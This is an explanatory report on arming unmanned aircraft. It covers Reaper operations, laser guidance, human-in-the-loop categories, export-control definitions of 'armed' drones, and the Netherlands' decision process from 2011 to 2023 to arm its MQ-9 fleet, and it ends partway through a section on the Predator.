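# The decision to arm unmanned systems and the place of human control over their weapons

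## Remotely piloted aircraft, guided weapons and autonomy

A remotely piloted aircraft has no one on board; a crew flies it from a ground station over a radio or satellite link. Armed forces use the large models mainly for surveillance, circling over one area for many hours while cameras send video to people who may be on another continent. Many of these aircraft can also carry missiles and bombs. Some states armed theirs from the start, while others bought or leased them unarmed and had to decide, sometimes years later, whether to add weapons. Parliaments, soldiers and ethicists have long argued about that later step, partly over the weapons and partly over how much of the decision to use force people should keep.

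The American MQ-1 Predator, the best-known armed drone, flew unarmed over Bosnia from 1995 and first launched a Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile, on 16 February 2001. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan before the end of that year. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of arming drones back further, to American trials of the BGM-34 family of remotely piloted vehicles in the early 1970s. That programme ended partly because an arms-control treaty of 1979 treated the latest version as a cruise missile. By 2021 at least 20 countries had armed drones.

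### The aircraft, its crew and its link

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is a good example of the type. It is 11 metres long, with a 20-metre wingspan and a single propeller engine. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists an empty weight of about 2.2 tonnes and a payload of 1.7 tonnes. It cruises slowly, at about 370 kilometres an hour, but can stay up for 27 hours, or 34 in an extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* profile.

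A sensor turret holds infrared and daylight cameras and a laser that can measure the distance to an object and mark it for a weapon. Radar can image the ground through cloud. Weapons and extra fuel tanks hang from mounting points under the wings, called pylons or hardpoints. The MQ-9 has six, according to Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*, and can carry up to eight Hellfires or a mix of missiles and guided bombs. The newer MQ-9B has nine. Belgium received its first MQ-9B in 2025 and chose to fly the type unarmed at first, although Army Recognition's *Belgium Debuts U.S.-Made MQ-9B SkyGuardian Drone at Florennes Air Base* (2025) quotes defence officials confirming that it is ready to take weapons.

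The U.S. Air Force prices four Reapers with their sensors, a ground control station and a satellite link as a single set, at $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. The basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and laser and guides the weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required, according to the 162nd Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. In American operations, a small team near the area of operations usually handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

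The satellite link delays both commands and video. A command travels from the ground station through land networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video returns by the same route. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the delay at between 0.25 and 1.0 second each way. Part of this delay is unavoidable because a satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, and a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to get there and back down. Excluding the crew's thinking time, half a second to two seconds pass between the camera recording a moving car and the crew's response reaching the aircraft. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 to 28 metres in that time.

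How much the delay matters depends on the task. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with various amounts of added delay. In the high-speed fights, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered a pilot's score by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would probably mean losing an even contest. An aircraft circling above a building has a far easier job. Satellites in low orbit shorten the signal's path. SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reported a significant cut in delay from an early test but gave no figure.

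### How a laser-guided missile finds its target

The Hellfire missile has a seeker in the nose, a warhead, a rocket motor and a control section that steers it. Air Combat Command's *AGM-114* (2022) fact sheet describes its guidance as "semi-active laser", which means that the missile detects laser light that someone else must shine on the target.

In a Reaper strike, the sensor operator centres the camera on an object and switches on the laser designator, which sends out a narrow beam of infrared pulses at a set rhythm that serves as a code. The missile's seeker responds only to that code, so several crews can work in one area without drawing each other's weapons. After the pilot fires, the seeker detects the light reflected off the target, and the missile steers towards it until it hits. The missile has no stored description of a tank or a person, so the operator must keep the laser on the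 intended target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999) sets out several conditions for laser guidance to work. The designator and the weapon must each have a clear line of sight to the target. Cloud, smoke and dust weaken or scatter the beam. The beam also spreads with distance. A beam with a divergence of one milliradian widens by a thousandth of the distance it travels, so its spot is one metre wide at one kilometre and five metres wide at five. If the spot is larger than the target, some of the light hits nearby objects, and the seeker may detect reflections from them.

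Two features of laser guidance affect human control over the weapon. First, another aircraft or a soldier on the ground can aim the laser designator for the aircraft that fires. The Air Force lists "buddy-lase", marking a target for someone else's weapon, among the Reaper's tasks. Even an unarmed drone can therefore take part in a strike if it carries a designator. Second, nobody can recall the weapon after release. The operator can still move the laser spot, within limits, while the weapon is in flight. If the operator switches the laser off, the weapon loses its guidance and continues in the direction of release, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned may put friendly troops in more danger.

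### Flying without a pilot and choosing a target

People often use "drone" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, which conflates remote piloting, automated flight and autonomous target selection.

Remote piloting concerns only where the pilot sits. A human still controls every turn, climb and change of speed on the MQ-9, but from a great distance, according to The National Interest's *Revolutionary Leap*. In automated flight, software does some or all of the flying; the MQ-9B, for example, can take off and land automatically. In autonomous target selection, software chooses what to attack, which neither remote piloting nor automated flight requires.

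An aircraft can fly itself without choosing what to attack because the two tasks need different information. Flight software compares a few measurements, such as position, height and speed, with the values the planned route requires, and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. It needs no data about who or what is on the ground. Targeting software has to find an object in the sensor data, sort it into a class such as "radar" or "tank", and pass the result to a weapon. It is also much harder to check, because instruments can measure whether a landing went well, but whether a man on a screen is a fighter may depend on facts that no camera records. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) treats autonomy in mobility and in targeting under separate headings. A weapon can also select targets without being able to move, as a fixed sentry gun does when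 it fires at anything moving in front of it.

American policy makes a similar distinction. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may still track objects, rank the selected targets or time the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" does not. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, or munitions that an operator steers by laser. A surveillance drone that takes off, patrols and lands without a pilot would therefore fall under the policy only if it were armed.

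Other governments define autonomous weapons differently, and their delegations were still sharply divided at talks in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses simpler labels, based on the human's role in a loop of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, firing and looking again. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of the US Congress, matches each label to one of the Pentagon's categories.

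A weapon with a human *in the loop* engages only targets that a person has selected. In the crew of a Reaper armed with Hellfire missiles, for example, one member holds the laser on the chosen target and another fires.

With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among decades-old systems that can engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Some of these weapons are useless unless they fire faster than a person can react. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* reports that the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz describe such a weapon as needing no approval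 to fire, though a person can stop it from firing again.

When the human is *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and attacks their source. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Harpy's manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous.

Writers do not apply these labels consistently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives as its example of "on the loop" a self-aiming rifle that times the shot after a human selects the target. By the Pentagon's definitions that rifle is semi-autonomous, and so "in the loop". The entry also places the Phalanx out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's. The point about speed is fair, since an off switch, which a sentry gun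 also has, gives little control to someone who cannot reach it in time. The entry concludes that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is generally one of degree.

Hardware alone does not show whether a weapon's operator is in the loop or on it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to argue that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on what it can do. Autonomy is also separate from sophistication. A sentry gun that shoots at any movement is a crude machine with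 nobody in the loop, while the Reaper is complex and has two people in it.

The largest omission from the phrase "in the loop" is what happens before the crew fires, including how long the person had to decide, how good the picture on the screen was, and who approved the strike. American policy relies heavily on decisions made before firing. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no rule that a human must always be in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

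### Loitering munitions

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a class of weapon between the drone and the missile. A loitering munition is a one-way drone with a built-in warhead that flies to an area, searches or waits there for a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Barrie and colleagues avoid the popular name "kamikaze drone" because operators normally expect to get a drone back. Flight times vary widely. In their tables, the Israeli Harop can stay in the air for nine hours and the Turkish Kargu for 15 minutes. Azerbaijan used loitering munitions extensively in its 2020 war with Armenia, including to destroy air-defence launchers.

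A loitering munition is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz sketches a more autonomous design that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and searches for Russian tanks using an algorithm trained on pictures of them. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but not the specific tank.

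A state that buys loitering munitions is buying weapons, because the warhead is built in. Arming an aircraft like the Reaper can be a separate, later decision, since the same airframe can fly for years with only cameras before it receives missiles. That decision raises the questions of what changes when the aircraft is armed and who decides to use the missiles.

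## What separates a weaponisable system from a weaponised one

A Reaper with empty pylons is nearly the same machine as one carrying four Hellfires. An unmanned aircraft is weaponisable if its makers or owners have prepared it to take weapons, even though it cannot use any yet. It is weaponised, or armed, once it has an integrated weapon and its owner has the munitions and crews to use it. The change takes several steps, and official documents differ on which step makes an aircraft armed.

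The number of countries counted as having armed drones depends on how "armed" is defined. Holland Michel (2020), in *Unarmed and Dangerous*, reports that 95 countries had military drones in active service, but only 12 were confirmed operators of armed ones. Another 22 were buying or developing armed drones, or had flown them in the past. A further 14 had drones that could technically carry weapons but very probably did not. The count excludes loitering munitions.

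### From bare airframe to authority to fire

Many small surveillance drones have no attachment point strong enough to hold a weapon, no wiring to that point and no software to release the weapon. To arm such an aircraft properly, engineers have to redesign part of it. They must check that the wing can bear the load and that the aircraft stays under control when the weight suddenly leaves one side.

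An aircraft is weaponisable if it has mounting points to bear the load, wiring to carry power and data, and software that lets the crew select a weapon, check its condition and release it. This equipment is weak evidence of the owner's intentions, because the same mounting points hold fuel tanks and sensor pods. *The Netherlands To Upgrade Their MQ-9A Capabilities*, published by the manufacturer General Atomics, lists 1,361 kilograms of external load for the Reaper, a model that several air forces have flown without weapons.

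Two aircraft of the same model can differ in how ready they are to carry weapons. The Netherlands ordered four unarmed Reapers in 2018, solely for surveillance, and received the first in 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *Netherlands doubles order of MQ-9 Reaper drones, plans to arm them* (2023). When the Dutch government announced in 2023 that it would arm the fleet, those four needed an upgrade before they could carry bombs or missiles. The defence publisher Janes reported that the additional aircraft due in 2026 would not need one.

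The next step, integration, joins one munition to one type of aircraft. Engineers confirm that the weapon fits, that it exchanges data correctly with the aircraft, and that the aircraft's transmitters do not interfere with it. Test crews then release it at various speeds and heights to check that it falls or flies clear of the airframe. An airworthiness authority certifies the combination within the tested limits, and approval for a bomb does not extend to a missile. A small air force can share this work, as the Dutch did when they developed weapons software for the Reaper with France, Italy and Spain. Janes lists three munitions that the Dutch planned to use as a result: two types of 500-pound guided bomb and the Hellfire.

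The exporting country may keep some control over what a buyer adds to a drone. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Unmanned Aerial Systems* requires buyers of armed drones to agree not to integrate foreign or unauthorised American systems onto them without prior U.S. consent.

A force can't use a certified weapon until it has a stock of it and people who can store, load and fire it. The Dutch defence ministry aimed to have its first munitions and an initial capability by 2025 and a full capability in 2028, five years after the announcement, even though Dutch Apache helicopters already carried Hellfires. It put the cost of the weapons package at between $108 million and $270 million. A drone photographed with missiles under its wings may not be armed, because crews practise with dummies. Janes judged that a Hellfire and a bomb on a Dutch Reaper were probably training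 versions.

Finally, a commander sends the aircraft out with live weapons and authority to fire. That authority comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, against whom and on whose authority a force may shoot. An armed fleet can still fly a mission with empty pylons, or with missiles that nobody has permission to use. Most armed flights end without a shot. Holland Michel cites figures showing that British Reapers carried out 398 strikes in 2,423 missions over Iraq and Syria between October 2014 and December 2018. British crewed jets made strikes on 1,238 of their 2,979 missions, a far higher share.

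The last steps are the easiest to reverse. A commander can withdraw permission to fire with one order, and a ground crew can take missiles off an aircraft in hours. Selling the missiles or moving them to other aircraft takes longer, and crews lose their skill gradually if they stop practising. Integration is much harder to undo, because the software, the test results and the engineers' knowledge remain even if the certificate lapses. A government that disarms its drones therefore probably still has weaponisable aircraft, which it could rearm much faster than it first armed them.

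### Three official definitions

Governments mostly need a definition when a drone crosses a border, so the best-known ones come from agreements on arms transfers.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary record of the weapons that states exported and imported in the previous year. In 2016, a UN group of governmental experts recommended adding unmanned combat aircraft to the Register's combat aircraft category. The current wording, as given on the UN disarmament office's page *Armed uncrewed systems*, covers fixed-wing drones "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or other weapons.

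The verbs "designed", "modified" and "equipped" refer to different steps. An aircraft "equipped" to engage targets has a weapon integrated, and a "modified" one is a converted surveillance drone. "Designed" applies much earlier, to an aircraft whose maker meant it to fight, whether or not the customer ordered weapons. A government that exports Reapers without weapons could argue either way, because the type is designed for strikes but the aircraft it delivers may be unable to carry them out.

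A later decision to arm may never appear in the Register. If a state imports unarmed drones and arms them five years later, its second import consists only of munitions. The Register's missile category starts at a range of 25 kilometres, well beyond the reach of a Hellfire, and it has no category for guided bombs. *Armed and dangerous?*, Grand-Clément's summary of UN webinars held in 2024, also describes national production as a grey zone that states may choose not to report.

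The second definition dates from October 2016, when the United States published a declaration on the export and use of "armed or strike-enabled" drones. Jensen's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (2016) reports that 48 countries had signed by the end of the month, but that China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates had not. The text, reproduced in CNAS's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled* (2016), groups armed drones with those that have "equipment related uniquely to the deployment or delivery of weapons". Lawfare, a website on national security law, takes that phrase to define "strike-enabled".

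On this reading, a drone with a missile launch rail qualifies even if its owner has no missiles. Because of the word "uniquely", a pylon that also holds fuel tanks would not be enough, nor would a camera. The declaration has little force, however. Its five principles include voluntary reporting of exports, and Grand-Clément describes the effort as stalled.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement, now of 35 countries, that began in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A large drone could also deliver these weapons, so the strictest category, Category I, includes any complete unmanned aircraft that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, whether or not it is armed. Members are supposed to refuse such exports except on rare occasions.

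The definitions in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) make the test very broad. "Payload" means all the mass an aircraft can carry that does not help keep it flying, so cameras count as well as bombs. "Capable of" means suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured the aircraft for it. "Range" means the distance the aircraft could fly one way on its most economical flight profile, whatever the limits of its radio link. The annex names reconnaissance drones. A Reaper, which can carry more than three times the 500-kilogram threshold, belongs in Category I even without launch rails, and so would a large enough cargo drone with no provision for weapons.

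The United States has loosened how it applies the regime without changing this text. In 2020 it began to treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which has no such presumption against export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, according to a Reuters report cited in Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025).

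The scope of the change is unclear. The missile analyst Tom Karako wrote in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* that it applies to "certain" drones, but said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that it applies to all of them. He supports the change, arguing that drones are aircraft and have become too common to deserve special treatment. Whatever its scope, the new policy also does not depend on whether a drone is armed. Officials who review a fighter sale weigh the buyer and the likely use, and they can do the same for a Reaper with or without missiles.

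A newer American rule, in force since 13 August 2026, distinguishes civil drones from military ones. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, exporters should review a drone for control as a military aircraft if its maker added even one feature for a military customer that a civil version would lack. The feature can be minor and need not relate to weapons.

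### Unarmed drones in another aircraft's strike

The table applies each definition to four awkward cases. Its last column uses the practical test from the start of this section, which requires an integrated weapon, munitions for it, and crews able to use it.

| Case | UN Register | 2016 declaration | MTCR | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that marks targets with a laser | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered only if large or long-range | Not armed |
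| Shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade | Probably not covered | Covered once armed, but not when sold | Not covered | Armed |
| Loitering munition | Unclear | Covered | Covered only if long-range | Armed |
| Walking robot with a rifle | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Armed |

Unarmed drones have marked targets by laser for other aircraft since at least November 2001, when American Predators did so for AC-130 gunships over Afghanistan. Holland Michel cites an Air Force tally of more than 1,660 such operations by Predators and Reapers between January 2010 and February 2017, some of them possibly for other drones. The French Air Force used unarmed Reapers in the Sahel to mark targets for Mirage jets and Tiger helicopters.

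The resulting explosion can be much larger than any the drone could have caused if armed. In 2020 the biggest bomb on any American drone weighed 500 pounds, while the heaviest laser-guided bomb a crewed aircraft could drop on the same laser spot weighed 5,000. The drone's crew bears some responsibility for where the weapon lands. Britain's defence ministry recognises this by letting its Reapers mark targets for other countries' aircraft only if the strike complies with the Royal Air Force's own rules of engagement.

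The 2016 declaration suits this case best. A laser designator has few uses apart from guiding weapons, but troops sometimes use one to point out a place, so a strict reader of "uniquely" could object. In April 2018 the State Department used almost the same term when it let manufacturers sell unarmed drones with "strike-enabling" equipment, such as designators, directly to foreign militaries instead of through the government's own sales programme.

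The declaration's definition does not work for drones that contribute only pictures. In August 2014 a small camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy shortly before artillery destroyed more than 200 vehicles. In December 2011 an unarmed American Predator filmed a group of people near the Turkey-Iraq border who analysts thought might be Kurdish fighters. The United States passed the information to Turkey, which bombed the group and killed 34 civilians. Cameras are not unique to weapons, and a definition broad enough to include every drone whose video might lead to a strike would include nearly every military drone, so "armed" would no longer be a useful distinction.

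### Grenades on quadcopters and drones that are weapons

A shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is armed, but its owner can skip most of the steps an air force goes through. No authority certifies the combination, and training may consist of a few practice drops. The owner can reverse the change just as easily by removing the grenade. "Weaponisable" means very little here, since it would describe almost any drone that can lift a small load.

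The Register probably excludes this quadcopter because its wording for rotary-wing drones requires an "integrated fire control and aiming system". That requirement makes sense for the attack helicopters in the same category, but the quadcopter has no such system, since its operator watches a camera picture and lets a grenade drop. The wording for fixed-wing drones lacks this requirement and includes bombs, so a model aeroplane carrying the same grenade would arguably count.

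Drones can be armed after export, which is a bigger problem than the declaration's wording. The term "armed" fits the quadcopter once it carries a grenade, but on the day of export it was an ordinary consumer product. Grand-Clément points out that many commercial components fall outside export controls, and that armed groups can build capable systems from them. Under the August 2026 rule, American companies can export most drones with an endurance of less than three hours and a range under 300 kilometres to most destinations without a licence. Restrictions remain on military buyers, embargoed countries and some sensitive equipment.

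Loitering munitions, by contrast, have a built-in warhead, so they are never unarmed, and a buyer needs only trained crews and permission to fire. Some product families are partial exceptions. Anduril, for example, sells its Altius drone in both a surveillance version and a version with a warhead.

A loitering munition is clearly armed, but officials have trouble deciding whether it is an aircraft or a missile. The Register's wording fits an aircraft that carries missiles or bombs better than one that is itself the bomb. A US notice to Congress from July 2026, published by GovInfo, describes the Switchblade 300s offered to Greece as lethal miniature aerial missiles. The MTCR avoids the problem by counting cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft, so any loitering munition with a range of 300 kilometres or more comes under at least its looser Category II. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*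 (Zinke, 2026), a proposal in the US Congress, would make the distinction matter again by treating drones "designed to be reusable" as crewed aircraft for export purposes, while leaving one-way drones under the missile rules.

### Guns on walking robots

A land robot can carry a gun and still meet none of the three definitions. Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2018), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, give the example of the Warrior, a tracked robot made by the American company iRobot. It is too light to be a battle tank under the Register and has no 75-millimetre gun. Nor is it an armoured combat vehicle, because it cannot carry four infantrymen and may lack a weapon of high enough calibre. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) describes a similar gap at sea, where armed drone boats are far below the warship category's 500-tonne threshold and generally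 carry no missiles or torpedoes.

A robot with legs is even further from the definition. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which uses wording close to the Register's, defines armoured combat vehicles as "tracked, semi-tracked, or wheeled" vehicles with armour. They must also be able to carry a squad, or else have a missile launcher or a weapon of at least 12.5 millimetres. In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a 6.5-millimetre rifle on its back at an army trade fair in Washington. The robot has no armour, and its rifle is about half the required calibre. Neither the 2016 declaration nor the MTCR applies to ground vehicles. A state could voluntarily report the rifle as a small arm, but the Register has no category for the robot itself.

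A year later, in October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to look into customers' intended uses where possible. Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter. The six companies said they worried that armed versions of robots sold to the public could cause harm and destroy trust in the whole industry, but they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

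Unlike the three government texts, the pledge applies directly to the act of arming. A company that mounts a gun on its own robot breaks its promise even if the robot never crosses a border. But the promise does not bind customers, and a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people fire it over the internet despite the company's protests. A manufacturer can refuse repairs and software updates to a customer who arms a robot, but it cannot easily stop someone from attaching a gun.

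The practical test is the most sensible way to tell whether a machine is armed, because it works for a quadcopter, a loitering munition or a walking robot, regardless of shape, weight or range. But it is a poor guide to whether a state's drone crews take part in killing, since a Reaper that marks targets for other aircraft counts as unarmed. That Reaper is better described as "strike-enabled". A government that keeps weapons off its drones still has to decide whether their crews may guide weapons fired by others.

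## How a decision to arm differs from a decision to buy

A government that wants unarmed Reapers has to make a case for surveillance. Its parliament asks whether the armed forces need better intelligence, whether this is the right aircraft and what it will cost. If the government later wants to put missiles on the same aircraft, the debate moves to the use of force. Members then ask what the crews would attack, who would authorise the attacks, and why the country's jets and helicopters cannot do the job.

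The Netherlands made these two decisions five years apart and published a good deal about both. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2018) announced the purchase of four Reapers to parliament. The ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), also a letter to parliament, set out the plan to arm them on 23 May 2023. The table compares the two decisions.

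| | Purchase (2018) | Arming (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the forces need their own long-range surveillance drone? | Should its crews be able to attack what they find? |
| Who decides | The government, after informing parliament | The government, after informing parliament, which had already voted in favour |
| Investment | €179 million | €100–250 million, without the changes to the aircraft |
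| Yearly running cost | €25 million in peacetime | About €0.5 million extra |
| Main checks | American agreement to sell; airworthiness | American agreement to sell the weapons; certification of each weapon on the aircraft; legal review of new weapons; training |
| How to undo it | Sell or retire aircraft with a planned life of 20 years | Move the munitions to other aircraft; the software and pylons remain |

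### The Dutch decision, 2011–2023

The defence minister, Hans Hillen, told parliament in December 2011 that the armed forces wanted four long-endurance drones. The requirement, set out in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2011), did not include weapons, but Hillen added that the aircraft had to be able to serve "simply" as a weapons carrier if the forces ever wanted one. He also wanted a laser for marking objects as standard equipment and listed target acquisition among the four kinds of mission, so the drone would help other aircraft to strike from its first day in service, even if it was never armed.

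Members of parliament noticed the condition. In April 2012, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party asked whether the ministry would keep the option of arming open when it approached manufacturers. Hillen replied that the forces needed the drone for surveillance and that arming was "not at issue" (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Van Dijk and Hillen, 2012). His answer was accurate about the plans at the time but left out the condition he had set five months earlier.

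By November 2013 the Dutch Ministerie van Defensie was saying that the aircraft could be armed "with a limited adaptation", where it had earlier said "simply", and it promised to inform parliament before arming it. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, then asked what the adaptation would cost. The minister answered, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2014), that the ministry had not asked for a price because it did not need a weapons carrier. The Tweede Kamer was therefore considering the aircraft without knowing what it would cost to arm.

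In a committee debate a week later, Gerard Schouw of D66, a liberal party, asked how parliament could avoid "salami tactics", in which the government buys the drones unarmed and proposes weapons three or four years later. Ronald Vuijk of the VVD, the conservative-liberal governing party, replied that arming them was more than a simple technical step. It would take a large investment, so the government would have to bring a proposal to the House, and members could reject it on grounds of cost, need or principle. Neither man wanted to rule out weapons permanently. Schouw's party wanted to wait until the international ethical debate about armed drones had finished. The minutes in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2014) record that Vuijk would not accept that as a hard condition, because a threat might arise before the debate ended.

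The government kept the decision to buy separate from the decision to arm when it signed for the aircraft in 2018. The project did not include weapons, and adding them would need a new requirement procedure, with notice to parliament beforehand.

Parliament itself reopened the question of arming on 7 November 2019, more than two years before the first Reaper arrived, when members put forward two motions. De Roon (2019), in *Motie van het lid De Roon*, asked the government to take the steps needed to arm the aircraft. Bosman, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019), in *Motie van het lid Bosman c.s*, asked only to be told whether the requirement should change. The House adopted Bosman's motion. In January 2020 the ministry replied, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2020), that arming was technically possible and had military advantages but was not in its plans.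 It would ask the American authorities about options and costs. A year later, two members of the Party for the Animals urged the government to reconsider the idea of arming. The state secretary answered, in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Van Esch, Van Raan and Visser, 2021), that weapons were "not yet" in the plans.

The politics changed on 21 April 2022, eight weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when six members from six parties proposed that the House support arming the Reaper if the ministry saw a military need for it. Their short motion, *Motie van het lid Valstar c.s* (Valstar, Boswijk and colleagues, 2022), mentions the part that unmanned weapons had played in recent conflicts. The House backed it, the government's 2022 defence paper listed arming as a requirement, and the letter of May 2023 gave the details.

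The first Dutch Reapers reached their squadron in the same month as the motion, so the Netherlands settled the political question of arming them with almost no experience of flying its own aircraft unarmed. The squadron's analysts had some indirect experience because they were processing drone video before the aircraft arrived, and the ministry cited their work in 2020.

### The reasons and the bill

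The ministry argued mainly that arming the Reaper would save time. If an unarmed Reaper finds a target, its crew has to pass the information to another weapon system. The target may have moved by the time that weapon is ready, and the delay adds to the risk for troops nearby. An armed Reaper can watch for hours and attack at once. The ministry also argued that an armed Reaper could defend Dutch or allied troops in places where no other Dutch weapon is available. The state secretary added that qualified people would decide on every shot, as they do with crewed aircraft.

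The strength of the argument about time depends on how close the nearest armed jet is. If one is overhead, a Reaper crew can mark the target with a laser for the jet to bomb, so the drone's own missiles save little time, but if the nearest jet is half an hour away, they save half an hour. The ministry wrote that "experience" showed a clear advantage, but it gave parliament no case or figure showing how often a target had been lost because of such a delay. The argument is plausible, and the American experience described below supports it, but the Dutch papers contain too little information to judge how large the gain would be for the Netherlands.

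The new threat that the government cited in public is at best half of the explanation for the change. State secretary Christophe van der Maat wrote that the aircraft had not needed weapons in 2011 but that the threat had changed considerably since then, C4ISRNET reported. Yet the ministry had described the same advantages in nearly the same words in January 2020, two years before the invasion of Ukraine. The war probably did more to create the majority and the budget for arming the aircraft than to supply the reasons.

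In the 2014 debate, Vuijk called arming a considerable investment, while ministers spoke of a limited adaptation. The price supports Vuijk's view. The €100–250 million for munitions and related items is between a little over half and 1.4 times what the four aircraft cost in 2018, although it will arm a fleet of eight. The ministry told parliament that it already had most of these types of munitions, either on the F-35 fighter or on order for the Apache helicopter, so much of the money probably goes on larger stocks. The quantities are secret, but the ministry bases them on training needs, expected use in operations and NATO guidelines.

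The full cost cannot be calculated from the published papers. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensie Projectenoverzicht 2026* (2026) puts the pylons, launchers and changes to hardware and software, which ministers once called a limited adaptation, under a different project. That project also pays for the four additional aircraft, maritime radars and other sensors. Its budget is between €250 million and €1 billion, and the exact sum is commercially confidential.

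Parliament's influence shrank after the letter. The Ministerie van Defensie's internal memo *Nota DMP A-brief project 'Bewapening MQ-9'* (2023) explains that the project fell below a threshold of €250 million, so the state secretary could hand it to the ministry's procurement organisation once the House had dealt with the letter. Since then, members have followed the project through budgets and annual overviews. They get another say when the government wants to use the aircraft abroad, because the Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before sending forces to uphold the international legal order. However, that debate is about a mission and takes place after the weapons have been acquired.

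The ministry expected an initial armed capability in the third quarter of 2025. It rated the risks as low, apart from long delivery times in a tight munitions market. By May 2026, a late partial delivery had extended the schedule. A Dutch Reaper first flew with munitions on 20 August 2026, carrying practice rounds, according to Barton (2026) in *Netherlands flies armed MQ-9A for first time*. Flights with live munitions were to follow.

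### The Predator and the cruise missile treaty

The United States armed the Predator much faster, and for a similar reason. In the autumn of 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden. The crews could watch a place where he might be, but the nearest available weapons were cruise missiles on navy vessels, which needed hours to prepare and reach a target.

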